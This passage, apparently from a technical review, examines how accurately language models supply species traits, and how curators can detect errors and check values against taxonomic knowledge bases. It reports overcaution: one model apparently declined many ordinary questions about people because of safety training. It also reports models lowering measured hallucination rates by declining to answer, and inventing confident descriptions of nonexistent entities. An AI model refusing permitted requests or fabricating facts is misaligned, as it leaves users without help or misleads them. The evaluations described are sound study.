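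Claude Fable 5.1 gave the most right answers of any model, 68, but it also gave 22 wrong ones. Of the two late-2026 models, Gemini 4 Carbon is better for filling a trait database if a wrong value does more than about half as much harm as a right value does good. That is surely true for most curators, since people are more likely to look up a missing value than to recheck a wrong one.

The hallucination rate should never be read alone, because a model can lower it by declining to answer. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate in the current rankings, 4%. In an earlier version of the rankings, Artificial Analysis found a rate of 1% for MiniCPM5-1B, a model too small to store many facts. It must have declined almost every question it couldn't answer correctly. GPT-5 nano may have done well with invented microbes for the same reason, to a lesser degree.

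Recall remains a weak point even for models that excel at other tasks. HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 very hard questions, is split evenly between knowledge and reasoning. Artificial Analysis reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 78% on the reasoning questions and 58% on the knowledge questions, while GPT-6 Astra scored 78% and 50%. The two halves may also differ in difficulty for people, so the gap can't be attributed to weak recall alone. Still, it is consistent with the finding in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that better training has improved reasoning much faster than knowledge of obscure facts.

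None of these benchmarks includes many questions about species' traits, and their makers choose questions that models find hard, so a net score of 54 can't be turned into an error rate for beetles. A leading model might do better on beetles, because it can guess from the genus, or worse, because the species is more obscure than anything in the test. The tendency to decline to answer probably does carry over. A curator who repeated Münch and colleagues' trait experiment today with Gemini 4 Carbon, and allowed it to answer "I don't know", would probably get fewer values and a much smaller share of wrong ones.

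### Colours

No published study seems to have measured how often models give the wrong colour for an obscure species. The tests described earlier covered the colours of carrots, apples and other common objects, and Münch and colleagues' ten traits don't include colour.

Moore comes closest, but the audit doesn't report how accurate Grok's answers about colour are. Seven of the questions put to Grok are about whether an organism has any noticeable green, black, blue, orange, yellow, red or white colouring, which makes about 250,000 answers across 35,856 species. The rules based on broad groups could hardly have covered most of them, since colour varies widely within groups such as birds and beetles.

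Yes/no questions about each colour suit variable species well. For *Linckia laevigata*, "yes" is correct for both blue and orange, so no single word has to describe the whole species. But these questions are easier to answer correctly than a question asking for *the* colour, so accuracy on them would overstate how well Grok could describe an animal. "Noticeable" is also vague enough that two biologists might disagree about a brown beetle with a faint red edge.

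A biologist could check a few hundred of the species against their formal descriptions within weeks. The check should use species that differ in colour from the rest of their genus, because a group-level guess gives the right answer for the others. The "no" answers would need the most care, since a description of a blue specimen doesn't rule out orange ones elsewhere.

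## When is the model's own knowledge enough, and how can one tell?

A curator who fills a colour column with a model's answers has no published error rate to go by. Looking up every value takes time, and many obscure species have no entry. In many cases, the curator can decide whether to trust the model from the kind of attribute alone. For the rest, the curator can weigh the effort of a lookup against the harm it is likely to prevent.

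| Kind of attribute | Example | Is the model's own value good enough? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared by a whole group | whether a bacterium forms spores | usually |
| Loose context | the background of a photograph | usually, since many values are acceptable |
| Sets one species apart | a beetle's leg colour | only if people have written a lot about it |
| Changes or needs judgement | conservation status | no |

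### Shared traits and loose context

A model can give the value of a trait that related species share without having learned anything about the species itself, which is why models did well on spore formation and on placing species in families. How widely a trait is shared depends on the group. Münch and colleagues averaged accuracy across the traits they tested for each of 30 orders of microbes, and the averages ranged from 72% to 92%. The highest-scoring order is in the same phylum as the order containing *Streptomyces*, which averaged 74%.

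A curator can use values already in the database to estimate how often a guess based on a species' genus will be wrong. If 99% of the recorded species in a genus share a value, guessing that value for another species in the genus will be wrong about 1% of the time, provided the recorded species are typical.

Details that can vary, such as a picture's background, are even easier for a language model to supply from its own knowledge. ARMADA takes backgrounds from a language model, and a sea star can lie on sand, rock or coral without making the picture wrong.

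Everyday objects fall somewhere between these two kinds. In *AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts*, Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) asked people whether properties such as "has wheels" were true of concepts such as "alligator". They then tested several models on the 6,122 pairs on which everyone agreed. The best method had Flan-T5, a small model, answer first and GPT-4o recheck every "true", which worked better than GPT-4o alone.

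Their measure, d′, compares how often a model accepts true properties with how often it accepts false ones. A score of zero means the model can't tell them apart, and the best method scored above 3. If the two kinds of error were equally common, a d′ of 3 would mean accepting 93% of true properties and 7% of false ones. Because most properties are false of most objects, that 7% could still produce many false values. The full list had about 8,200 properties, and the models accepted roughly 700 per object. Accepting 7% of the other 7,500 would add about 500 false values. The real number is probably much lower, because the recheck reduces false acceptances, though it also rejects some true properties. The test also left out the roughly 40% of pairs on which people disagreed, which are presumably the hard ones.

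Colour associations are looser. Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Estimate Fine-Grained Human Color–Concept Associations*, had GPT-4 rate how strongly each of 71 colours goes with various concepts, and found a strong correlation with people's ratings. In an earlier version of the study, Mukherjee, Rogers and Schloss (2024) reported an average correlation of 0.67 over 70 concepts, compared with 0.93 between two groups of people. Correlations for individual concepts ranged from 0.08 to 0.93. GPT-4 came close to the human figure for "lion" and fell well short for "boat". Boats come in any colour, so a poor match isn't a factual error, and a designer choosing colours for a chart can accept it. In one experiment, people sometimes understood charts better with GPT-4's colours than with colours based on human ratings.

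Models seem weaker on what people learn through the senses. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared models' and people's ratings of about 4,442 concepts. Here "grounding" means sensory experience, not checking against a record. According to Hong Kong Polytechnic University, the models' ratings were closest to people's on features unrelated to the senses or movement, and models trained on pictures as well as text came closer than text-only ones.

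Even models trained on pictures have gaps in their knowledge. *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues, 2026) used the 480-colour board of a party game to compare 162 models with 325 people. The models, which match words to images and are not chatbots, agreed well with people on food and plants, but much less on abstract words and pop culture. When a model was badly wrong, it had often chosen the same default blue.

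### Distinguishing traits and changing facts

To know the value of a trait that separates a species from its relatives, a model must have learned it from text about that species. There is little direct evidence of how often models have learned such values, apart from a small literature check by Münch and colleagues that found wrong cell shapes.

A typical value can even override what an image shows. *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) tested models on images of objects with no colour in them. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen 3.5 9B still named a colour in 15–25% of cases, evidently the object's usual one. Claude Opus 4.6 and the human participants never did. The models didn't make this mistake with plain shapes, which have no usual colour. Some models may therefore describe an orange *Linckia laevigata* in a photograph as blue, the colour the species is known for.

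Conservation status is a different problem because it depends on what a committee has decided and when. In Uryu's test, models gave the right category for 49% of Data Deficient species but only 9% of Near Threatened ones. Uryu also cites an estimate that 56% of Data Deficient species may be threatened. A model that answers "Endangered" for one of these species could be right about its risk of extinction but still give the wrong official category.

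*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without internet access. The best model answered 90.5% of multiple-choice questions correctly, but when the models had to write out their answers, none scored above 0.45 out of 1 for correctness. Only about half of the legal provisions they cited were correct. Higher relevance scores tended to go with lower correctness scores (a rank correlation of −0.46), so a fluent, responsive answer is not evidence of knowledge. Trait studies that offer a list of options may overstate accuracy in the same way as the multiple-choice questions did here.

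Many facts are more stable than these. Giordano and Razniewski classified 100 random subjects from their benchmark and judged that what is known about them would never change for 46, was unlikely to change for 29, and was likely to change for 25. A curator should take values that are likely to change from a current official source and record the date, however confident the model is. If a species' old status appears many times in the training data, the model will give it confidently, so the signals described below won't reveal the error.

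### When a lookup is worth its cost

Suppose the model's value is wrong with probability *p*. The knowledge base has a value for this attribute of this species with probability *c* (its coverage), and that value is wrong with probability *e*, which includes cases where the program linked the name to the wrong entry. A wrong value does harm *L*, and a lookup costs *C*. If the knowledge base has no value, the curator keeps the model's.

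Without a lookup, the expected loss is *pL*. With one, it is *ceL* + (1 − *c*)*pL* + *C*. The lookup is therefore worthwhile when:

*c* × (*p* − *e*) × *L* > *C*

Say that a wrong value costs 100 minutes of people's time to discover and repair, and a lookup takes 2 minutes. The probabilities in this example are invented:

| Species | *p* | *c* | *e* | Minutes saved by a lookup | Worth 2 minutes? |
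| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common | 2% | 95% | 1% | 0.95 | no |
| Obscure, in a fairly full database | 40% | 30% | 5% | 10.5 | yes |
| Obscure, in a nearly empty one | 40% | 5% | 5% | 1.75 | no |

In the last row, a lookup isn't worthwhile even though the model is wrong 40% of the time, because the curator would nearly always find a blank. Rearranging the formula shows that a lookup is worthwhile when the model's error rate is above *e* + *C*/(*cL*). This threshold is about 3% for the common species, 12% for the obscure one in the fuller database and 45% for the one in the nearly empty database.

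If a wrong biosafety level did 100 times as much harm, a lookup would be worthwhile even for the common species, saving 95 minutes. But if *e* is larger than *p*, replacing the model's value makes things worse on average, however quick the lookup is.

The curator may also be able to leave the cell empty. If an empty cell costs *B*, because somebody will have to search for the value later, then the smaller of *pL* and *B* takes the place of *pL*:

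*c* × (min(*pL*, *B*) − *eL*) > *C*

When *B* is 15 minutes, an empty cell is better than a value that is wrong 40% of the time. A lookup in the fuller database saves 0.30 × (15 − 5) = 3 minutes, so the curator should do one and leave the cell empty if there is no entry. A lookup in the nearly empty database saves only half a minute, so the curator should leave the cell empty without doing one.

The quantities *p* and *c* aren't independent. Species with full entries tend to be the ones people have written about, and the model is more likely to be right about those, so the *p* in the formula should be the error rate among species the knowledge base covers. A curator who uses the average over all species will overestimate how much lookups help.

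### Popularity as a substitute for the error rate

Nobody knows *p* for an individual value, so the curator needs an observable signal that rises and falls with it. The curator can convert any such signal into an error rate by checking a sample of values at each signal level against the literature.

An entity's popularity is the easiest signal to use. *When Not to Trust Language Models* proposed a popularity threshold in 2022. The developer uses questions with known answers to find the popularity below which looking up the answer is more accurate than relying on the model's memory, then looks up everything below that point. Each attribute gets its own threshold, because a famous bridge's name is much easier to recall than its opening year. GPT-5's typical error on river lengths, for example, was about twice as large for the least viewed rivers as for the most viewed, so a threshold on page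 views would pick out many of the bad values.

The method fails when the mentions it counts don't describe the attribute in question. For example, a species can have hundreds of mentions but no description of its legs. Page views are also a poor guide among very obscure entities, where the curator most needs one. When a model can choose which facts to state, it may be less precise about popular subjects than obscure ones, as GPT-5.4 was.

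### Asking the model how much it knows

A curator can instead ask the model to rate its own knowledge and keep only the values for species it rates highly. Accuracy rose by only seven points between the lowest and highest ratings in the experiment by Münch and colleagues, but the average hides large differences between traits. For each trait, they picked the model that did best on the species it rated "extensive", and compared its accuracy on those with its accuracy on all species:

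| Trait | Change in balanced accuracy (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Gram staining | +28.7 |
| Causes plant disease | +11.5 |
| Biosafety level | +4.3 |
| Lives on or in a host | +3.2 |
| Motility | −0.5 |
| Tolerates extreme environments | −7.0 |

The gain for Gram staining, from 69.5% to 98.1%, may be partly an artefact of the rare Gram-variable species, which count heavily in balanced accuracy. If hardly any of them were rated "extensive", the score would rise sharply even if the model were no more accurate on the other species. Picking the best of many models on the same data also slightly inflates the gains.

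The filter also discards a lot. Münch and colleagues applied it to Grok 3 mini's answers about 15,256 sparsely documented species, and it produced new values for only 253 (less than 2%). This is expected, because a model with accurate self-ratings will give low ratings to most obscure species. Self-rating therefore helps least with the species that have the most missing data.

Models also differ in how closely their ratings follow the number of Google results for a species. The rank correlation was 0.70 for GPT-4 and 0.36 for GPT-4o mini. A rating for the whole species can't show whether the model knows a particular trait, so asking about each trait separately would probably be better.

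Declining to answer is also a form of self-rating, but it can reflect a developer's policy rather than a lack of knowledge. Giordano and Razniewski found that GPT-5.4 returned nothing for 32 of the 100 people in their test, compared with at most 16 of 100 subjects of any other type. They suspect that safety training made the model less likely to answer questions about people.

### Asking the same question again

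If a model is guessing, its guesses may vary. The usual procedure is to ask the same question several times with some randomness in the choice of words, and to use another program to group the answers that mean the same thing. "Brown" and "it is brownish" would normally go in one group. Semantic entropy then measures how spread out the answers are:

*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ

Here *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*. Fifteen answers of "brown" give an entropy of 0. Nine "brown", four "green" and two "red" give about 0.93, so the curator would look that value up.

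Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested this on trivia and science questions with four open models. They divided wrong answers into those that varied over 15 extra samples and those that the model repeated every time. Their measure was the probability that a method gives a wrong answer a higher error score than a right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The table shows the range over the four models and two sets of questions:

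| Method | Errors that vary | Errors repeated every time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of the words in the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same, with a second model's activity added | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

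The low figures for semantic entropy are true almost by definition, since an answer that never varies has an entropy of about 0 whether it is right or wrong. It is more telling that the other methods got worse too, although they don't use repeated samples. An error that a model always repeats evidently looks more like knowledge from the inside as well. Larger models made fewer errors that varied, but about as many repeated ones, so repeated errors make up a growing share of what is left. (The largest model in that comparison had 72 billion parameters, and the leading models of late 2026 may behave differently.)

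Errors from group-level guesses are likely to repeat across samples. In the earlier example of the ten-species genus, a model gives "brown" a probability of 70%, "green" 20% and "red" 10%. Tan and colleagues set the temperature, which controls the randomness, to 0.5. For a one-token answer, this squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, so 70% becomes 0.49/0.54, or 91%. All 15 samples will then be "brown" about 23% of the time (0.91¹⁵, using the unrounded probability), compared with less than 1% of the time at a temperature of 1.

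The problem is worse in a more uniform genus. If 95% of its species are black and the rest are red, and the model gives each species those same probabilities, all 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5 will be "black" about 96% of the time. The curator sees complete agreement for nearly every species, including the red ones. Raising the temperature would add variation equally to the black and red species, because the model doesn't distinguish between them and its samples reflect its uncertainty about the genus as a whole.

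### Asking another model

Different models are trained on different text and may make different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that, of the questions on which Qwen 2.5 14B repeated an error every time, Llama 3.1 70B did the same on only 9.6%. This is why adding a second model's internal activity helped. For one small Qwen model's answers, adding a large Llama model's activity raised the score on repeated errors from 0.83 to 0.88, slightly more than adding a large Qwen model's did.

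*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) seems to say the opposite. It reports that models often give the same answer even when both are wrong. In data from HELM, a collection of benchmarks, two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions they both missed. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both missed, which were about 22% of all the questions.

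The two results are compatible because they use different denominators. Tan and colleagues count every question on which Qwen repeats an error, including those that Llama gets right. The other study counts only questions that both models get wrong. If Llama answered 80% of the questions in Tan and colleagues' count correctly, 9.6% of the total would be nearly half of the remaining 20%. So a second model can catch many of the first one's mistakes, but when it is also wrong, it will quite often give the same wrong value and appear to confirm it.

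*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also found that more accurate models agree more on their errors, so comparing two of the best is a weaker check than a curator might hope. This makes sense for obscure species. Two good models will both have learned that the genus is mostly brown, and both will say "brown" for its green species too, so their agreement doesn't show which species are exceptions.

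Disagreement between models can also mislead. Münch and colleagues had 22 models rate their knowledge of 3,884 species, and all the models gave the same rating for only 91. Many of the sharpest disagreements seemed to come from the names. Taxonomists had recently moved *Metamycoplasma arthritidis* to a new genus, and the "pseudo" in *Rhodopseudomonas pseudopalustris* may have led some models to connect it with other organisms. A curator who looked up every disputed value would spend some time on species that the models have learned about under another name.

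### Names that don't exist

One can test how readily a model answers when it has no relevant knowledge by mixing invented species into the list, without marking them, and counting how many the model gives values for. This test can't show whether an individual value is reliable.

Giordano and Razniewski tested models on 100 subjects that don't exist, such as the Valdora Strait and the U-Bahn Dresden, with instructions to return an empty list for any unfamiliar subject. GPT-5.4 described 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 described 43 and Llama 4 Scout described 91. DeepSeek produced an average of 45 statements for each one it described, compared with 37 for real subjects in the main experiment. A few very long lists may account for the difference, but evidently a model doesn't always write less when it has no knowledge of the subject.

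The count can go out of date. One of the 100 names was "iPhone 19 Pro", which Apple may well release, and any published list can end up in the training text of later models. Inventing new names for each batch is safer.

A low count doesn't show that the values for real species are right, either, because a model can learn to recognise made-up names and still confuse two real beetles. An answer about an invented species can still be useful if the name combines a real genus with an invented second word, because the model can give a value that holds for the whole genus.

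Invented names can also reveal the model's default answer for a genus. A curator can ask for the leg colour of several invented species in a real genus, then ask about the real species. If the answer for a real species matches the default, there is no sign that the model knows anything about that species, and the curator should assign the value the error rate of a group-level guess. If the answer differs, something about the name has changed it. The model may know the species, or it may just be using a clue in the name, such as the "red-footed" in *rufipes*, so the invented names should not contain clues.

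### Looking up only the doubtful values

In adaptive retrieval, a program decides for each question whether to look something up. It gets the model's answer, calculates a signal such as popularity or semantic entropy, and consults the knowledge base only if the signal crosses a threshold. The 2022 method used popularity, so it treated every question about an attribute of the same species alike. Newer detectors, such as the two-model classifier that Tan and colleagues built in 2025, score each answer separately. They need access to the internal activity of both models, which rules out most commercial models for people outside the companies that make them.

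The decision rule shows when this is worth the trouble. Assume the same costs and probabilities as before, so that 20 of 1,000 values for common species are wrong. Suppose a signal flags 100 values, including 15 of the wrong ones. For obscure species in the fuller database, 400 of 1,000 values are wrong. Suppose the signal flags 500 of these values, including 300 of the wrong ones.

| Policy | Common: wrong values left | Common: total cost (minutes) | Obscure: wrong values left | Obscure: total cost (minutes) |
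| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never look up | 20 | 2,000 | 400 | 40,000 |
| Look up flagged values | 7 | 870 | 318 | 32,750 |
| Look up everything | 11 | 3,050 | 295 | 31,500 |

For the common species, looking up only the flagged values is best by a wide margin. It even leaves fewer errors than looking up everything, because a knowledge base that is wrong 1% of the time would introduce a few errors among the many values that were already correct. For the obscure species, looking up everything is best, because the values that the signal didn't flag are still wrong 20% of the time, well above the 12% at which a lookup becomes worthwhile. Adaptive retrieval therefore helps most where the model is usually right, and an imperfect signal adds little where the model is usually guessing. If each lookup took a person 20 minutes by hand, none of the obscure values would be worth looking up in that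 database, flagged or not.

These thresholds don't carry over from one model to another, or even between settings of one model. When Giordano and Razniewski ran Claude Opus 4.6 with low reasoning effort, it returned nothing for 90 of 500 subjects, and their sources supported 71% of its statements about the rest. With high effort, it returned nothing for only 15, and the supported share fell to 54%. A curator who had tuned a threshold at low effort would miss many of the errors the model makes at high effort, so curators need to check a new sample of values whenever they change the model or its settings.

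The program should also sort the attributes before it calculates any signal. It can accept a model's suggestion for a photograph's background without checking, but it should always fetch conservation status from the Red List. For other traits, such as leg colour, a signal can help when the species is well described. The main limit for obscure species is whether the knowledge base has an entry.

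## How is a value checked against a knowledge base or replaced from it?

Even when a knowledge base covers an obscure species, a program has to find the entry under whatever name the user typed, read the right field, and work out whether the model's value and the stored value mean the same thing when they are worded differently. A mistake at any step can make a correct answer look wrong or lead the program to replace it with a fact about another species.

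### The procedure

The program starts with a name, an attribute and the model's value. It then takes six steps:

1. Resolve the name. Correct the spelling and replace an old name with the currently accepted one. Stop if the name could mean two species and nothing settles which.
2. Link the accepted name to an entry in the knowledge base.
3. Retrieve every recorded value of the attribute, with its source and any conditions, such as region or depth.
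4. Translate the recorded values and the model's value into the same vocabulary and units.
5. Compare them.
6. Accept the model's value if it matches, replace it if the record rules it out, and otherwise leave it unresolved.

The result of checking a value depends on how many values the attribute can have. *Structured Prompt Interrogation and Recursive Extraction of Semantics (SPIRES)* (Caufield, Hegde and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for turning text into records using a schema that states, for each attribute, whether it takes one value or several and which values it allows. The result also depends on whether the recorded list of values is complete, because a value missing from an incomplete list may still be correct.

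| Attribute | Record | Model's value | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One value: year a species was first described | 1816 | 1840 | replace |
| Several values, complete list: national languages of Switzerland | German, French, Italian, Romansh | English | replace |
| Several values, perhaps incomplete: colours of a sea star | brown, pink, red, grey | blue | leave unresolved |
| Explicit exclusion: signs of a disease | does not cause deafness | deafness | remove |
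| Nothing recorded | blank | any | leave unresolved |

A match can also be incomplete. If the model answers only "brown" for the sea star in the table, the program should accept that value and add the other three values.

### Resolving the name

One species can have several scientific names. *Exploring a Large Language Model for Transforming Taxonomic Data into OWL* (2025) gives two common reasons: taxonomists find an older valid name that had been overlooked, or they reclassify the species after new evidence about how species are related. The cougar is *Puma concolor*, but many texts still call it *Felis concolor*. In *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could identify organisms in photographs, and accepted either the current name or a synonym. They took the synonyms from the Global Biodiversity Information Facility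 (GBIF), which combines species records from many institutions. GBIF's common names needed more work because some were in Swedish, Danish or Norwegian, which would have made a correct English answer look wrong.

Software corrects misspelled names fairly well. *Global Coordination and Standardisation in Marine Biodiversity* reports that the World Register of Marine Species has a matching tool that catches up to 95% of common misspellings and offers a pick-list when several names are possible. Letting a program choose by score is riskier. In an example from *taxize*, which describes a software package for looking up names, a search for the misspelled "Rosa california" returned the rose *Rosa californica* from one service with a score of 0.99 and "California" from another with a score of 1. A program that took the top score would have chosen "California".

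*The taxonomic name resolution service* lists harder problems. Experts may disagree about whether two names refer to the same species. Two authors may have given different species the same name (homonyms). Taxonomists may also have split a species in two, and an old record then can't be assigned to either of the resulting species without knowing where and when its author used the name.

Databases can also disagree about which name is accepted. *A cross-domain tropical species dataset with Chinese vernacular names* (2026) resolves these conflicts by a weighted vote among its sources, and a person reviews commercially important species and any case the vote doesn't settle. The dataset excludes a name if every source treats it as a synonym and none provides an accepted record. The log includes the sources, the votes and the reviewer's identity, so a curator who later finds a wrong value can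 check whether a wrong name caused it.

### Linking the name to an entry

For people, places and organisations, the program has to choose between entries with the same name. *Reranking Answers of Large Language Models with Knowledge Graphs* (2026) has GPT-5 mini pick out the entities in a question and give each one a title, then takes the first result from a Wikidata search for that title. This helps because the model can turn "Hamilton" into "Lewis Hamilton" when the question is about a race. But if the model leaves "Buffalo" as it is, the search gives the same first result for questions about the city and the football team, so it will be wrong for at least one of them.

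Linking is much less accurate for obscure entities. *Think Before You Link* (Pengpun, Khanuja and Neubig, 2026) tested models on captioned images in five Asian languages. The best earlier model linked 81% of names to the right Wikipedia article, but only about 43% for the 5% of entities with the fewest page views and about 44% for the 5% with the fewest Wikidata statements. Groups picked by different measures of rarity shared only 37% of their entities on average, so a developer who tests a linker only on unpopular entities will miss many that are popular but poorly documented.

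A correct value can easily be mistaken for a hallucination when the checking program fails to link it to the right entry in the knowledge base. *GOFAI meets Generative AI* (2025) checked facts from a language model against Wikidata and found that more than 95% matched once the program had identified the right entity. Most failures occurred when the program had to choose among entries with similar names, sometimes hundreds of them. The 95% covers only the facts the program could link, which are probably about better-known things, so it shouldn't be read as the model's accuracy on obscure ones.

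### Putting values into the same words

Even a correct entry may word a value differently from the model's output. "Gray" and "grey" are the same colour, and 0.5 cm is 5 mm, but a program can match "crimson" to "red" only if its vocabulary lists crimson as a kind of red.

For this, biologists use ontologies, which are controlled vocabularies that give each term an identifier and link it to broader terms. The Phenoscape Knowledgebase, a collection of curated anatomical descriptions, splits each description into a body part and a quality. *Frontier LLM-based agents can overcome the ontology curation bottleneck for natural phenotypes* (Balhoff and Lapp, 2026) gives the example of a backward-curving tooth in the upper jaw, where the part is the crown of a maxillary tooth and the quality is "recurved". A program searching for tooth shape can then find the animal, even if the paper describing it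 used neither of those words.

A program should look up the identifiers instead of having the model recall them. Caufield's team gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the names of 100 random terms from the Gene Ontology, a vocabulary for what genes do, and asked for their identifiers. Of its 100 answers, 3 were correct. When a program looked up the names instead, 98 were correct. Lookup doesn't help if the model changes the name first. With GPT-4 Turbo, the team got 18 of 100 disease identifiers right, and some of the errors occurred because the model had shortened a term such as "UV-induced skin damage, susceptibility to" to "skin damage". These are old models and today's probably recall more identifiers, but a lookup takes so little computation that there is little reason to rely on recall.

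Colours are hard to check because they shade into one another. Rayeed and colleagues score colour answers by how different the two colours look to people, so "red" for a brown wing loses fewer points than "green". A checking program could likewise accept any colour close enough to the recorded one. But a tolerance wide enough to match red with brown would be useless for telling a brown beetle from its red nearest relative.

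### Checking "blue" for *Linckia multifora*

In an invented example, a curator asks a model for the colour of *Linckia multifora*, the spotted relative of the blue sea star, and the model answers "blue".

*Linckia multifora* is the accepted name, but the program should also collect the species' old names, since older papers may describe its colour under those. The Australian Faunal Directory's *Species Linckia multifora (Lamarck, 1816)* lists *Asterias multifora*, *Linckia leachi* and *Linckia costae*. Two more are *Ophidiaster multiforis* and *Linckia typus*. GBIF's *Linckia typus Gray, 1840* places that last name under *L. multifora*, while GBIF's *Linckia typus Nardo, 1834* places the identical name under *L. laevigata*, the blue sea star. Only the author and year tell the two names apart, so a program that dropped them could file descriptions of blue animals under *L. multifora*.

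Next, the program retrieves the recorded colours: brown, pink, red or grey, with small red spots. It should keep the source of each value, because entries can contain discredited claims. For example, the Australian Faunal Directory quotes "les mers d'Europe" (the seas of Europe) as the origin of Lamarck's material, but gives the species' actual distribution as the Indo-Pacific.

The model's one-word answer, "blue", isn't among the recorded colours, but the list may be incomplete. Marine Life Photography's *Linckia multifora*, for instance, lists pink, red and grey but not brown. The Natural History Museum states that the species is always spotted, which rules out a plain blue animal but not a blue one with red spots, and "blue" could describe either.

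The program should therefore give the curator the recorded colours and leave "blue" marked as unresolved. It can add that blue is the best-known colour of *L. laevigata*, which suggests the model confused the two species. If the curator asks again and the model specifies blue without spots, the program can replace the value.

If the curator had asked about "*Linckia typus*" instead, the result would depend on the name's author. "Blue" would be correct for Nardo's name and unresolved for Gray's, and without an author the program should stop at the first step. The result could also change if taxonomists merged the two species, as the genetic results from Williams might lead them to do. The combined species would normally keep the older name, *L. laevigata*, and "blue" would match its entry even though neither the animals nor the model had changed.

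### Four ways to combine a model with a record

In this example, the program checked the answer after the model had given it. A developer can also bring in the record earlier.

| Design | What happens to "blue" |
| --- | --- |
| Put the record in the prompt | The model probably gives the recorded colours, and "blue" never appears |
| Check the answer afterwards | The program flags "blue" as unlisted |
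| Restrict the answer to recorded values | The model can't write "blue" |
| Let the model query the database | It depends on which entry and field the model finds |

In *Fully automatic extraction of morphological traits from the Web*, Marcos, van de Vlasakker and colleagues (2024, revised 2025) put the evidence in the prompt. Their program searches the web for a plant's scientific name and downloads the first 20 results. A small classifier picks out the sentences that describe the plant's appearance. Mistral Medium, a language model, then receives those sentences with a list of traits and their permitted values, and can answer that the information isn't available. When tested against three tables that botanists had compiled by hand, the program found values for more than half of the species-trait combinations, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) above 75%. But the search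 requires the exact name, so it misses pages that use only an old one.

Extra text in the prompt can also mislead a model. When Pengpun and colleagues gave the best earlier linking model the titles and descriptions of the five closest Wikipedia articles, its accuracy fell from 81.1% to 74.5%.

*Position* (2026), an overview of the field, describes a common loop for checking a draft after the model has written it. A program extracts the draft's claims and compares them with a knowledge base, then has the model revise the draft. *FactCorrector* (2026) marks claims as incorrect or unverified and instructs the model to correct the incorrect ones using only retrieved passages, not its own knowledge. If the passages disagree, the model is supposed to mention the disagreement. Some of the evidence for such loops is very limited. *Knowledge-Aware Self-Correction in Language Models via Structured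 Memory Graphs* (2025) tested its version on 20 prompts and made 7 corrections.

Checking afterwards has the advantage that the curator can see what the model originally answered. A restricted answer hides this. In constrained decoding, the program sets the probability of every disallowed token to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. Suppose, for *L. multifora*, a model gives blue a probability of 60%, brown 15%, red 10%, pink 5%, grey 2% and all other colours 8%. If the program allows only the four recorded colours, which have a total probability of 32%, then:

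*P*(brown) = 0.15 ÷ 0.32 ≈ 47%

Red gets 31%, pink 16% and grey 6%. The model correctly answers "brown", but the curator never learns that the model's first choice was the colour of another species.

*Constrained Decoding* (2026) argues that restricting a model to valid outputs generally improves its answers by shifting probability away from invalid ones. This works only if the valid outputs include the correct one. A model restricted to the two-colour list from ARMADA could not have answered "orange" for *L. laevigata*. A safer version allows any colour in the vocabulary, as well as "not recorded". This keeps the wording consistent, though the model can still choose the wrong colour.

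Two systems apply such restrictions with large knowledge bases. *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) retrieves candidate names and then lets the model write only those. A separator token lets the model give several answers, which is necessary for attributes such as colour. *ReFactX* (2025) restricts the model to whole facts in Wikidata. For example, once the model has begun to state the film director Danny Boyle's year of birth as a fact, it can write only the recorded year, 1956. This guarantees that the fact is in Wikidata, but the fact may not answer the question.

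A model can also write its own database queries, usually in a language called SPARQL. It needs help because the queries must use the database's own identifiers. In an example from *GRASP* (2025), a model working unaided never writes a fully correct query to find who was governor of Ohio at the end of 2011. GRASP lets the model explore the database before writing a query. *SPARQL-LLM* (2025) helps models query bioinformatics databases by providing example queries and automatic validation, for as little as $0.01 per question. Models that can reason seem to benefit from running their own searches. The best system Pengpun's team tested rose from 84.2% to 87.9% when it could do so, although failed searches still caused 72% of its remaining errors.

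Many obscure species have a blank in the relevant field, so it matters what such a system does when it finds nothing. GRASP can conclude that no query on the database answers the question. *KGVoyager* (2026) instructs the model never to return a query before verifying that its results answer the question. This prevents careless queries, but when the field is blank, it might also lead the model to query a related species whose field is filled in.

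If the knowledge base already has the value a curator wants, the simplest design is to copy it without querying the model. A model is more useful when the field is blank but somebody has published a description.

### Using the model as a reader

Many facts about obscure species are in print but not in any database. A model can extract them if a program gives it a species' published description, a list of traits, and an instruction to leave blank any trait the description doesn't mention. The model then only has to find the values recorded by the botanist who wrote the description.

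In *Large Language Models can extract morphological data from taxonomic descriptions*, Schmidt-Lebuhn and Knerr (2025) did this for Australian plants of the daisy family. They cropped 1,121 descriptions from scanned publications, converted the images to text, and had GPT-4o fill in a table of 51 characters, such as leaf length and petal colour. The prompt gave the units and, for many characters, examples of possible values. They then replaced old plant names with current ones and merged different wordings of the same value, such as "acute or obtuse" and "obtuse or acute". The work took a few days, and about half of the cells stayed blank.

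They then checked 109 of the descriptions by eye. Of the 2,921 cells that the model had filled, 168 (5.8%) contained an error:

| Error | Cells | Share of filled cells |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value belongs to another trait | 107 | 3.7% |
| False, although the text had the right value | 25 | 0.9% |
| Incomplete or imprecise | 18 | 0.6% |
| Not in the text at all | 7 | 0.2% |
| Confusing wording, wrong unit or scanning error | 11 | 0.4% |

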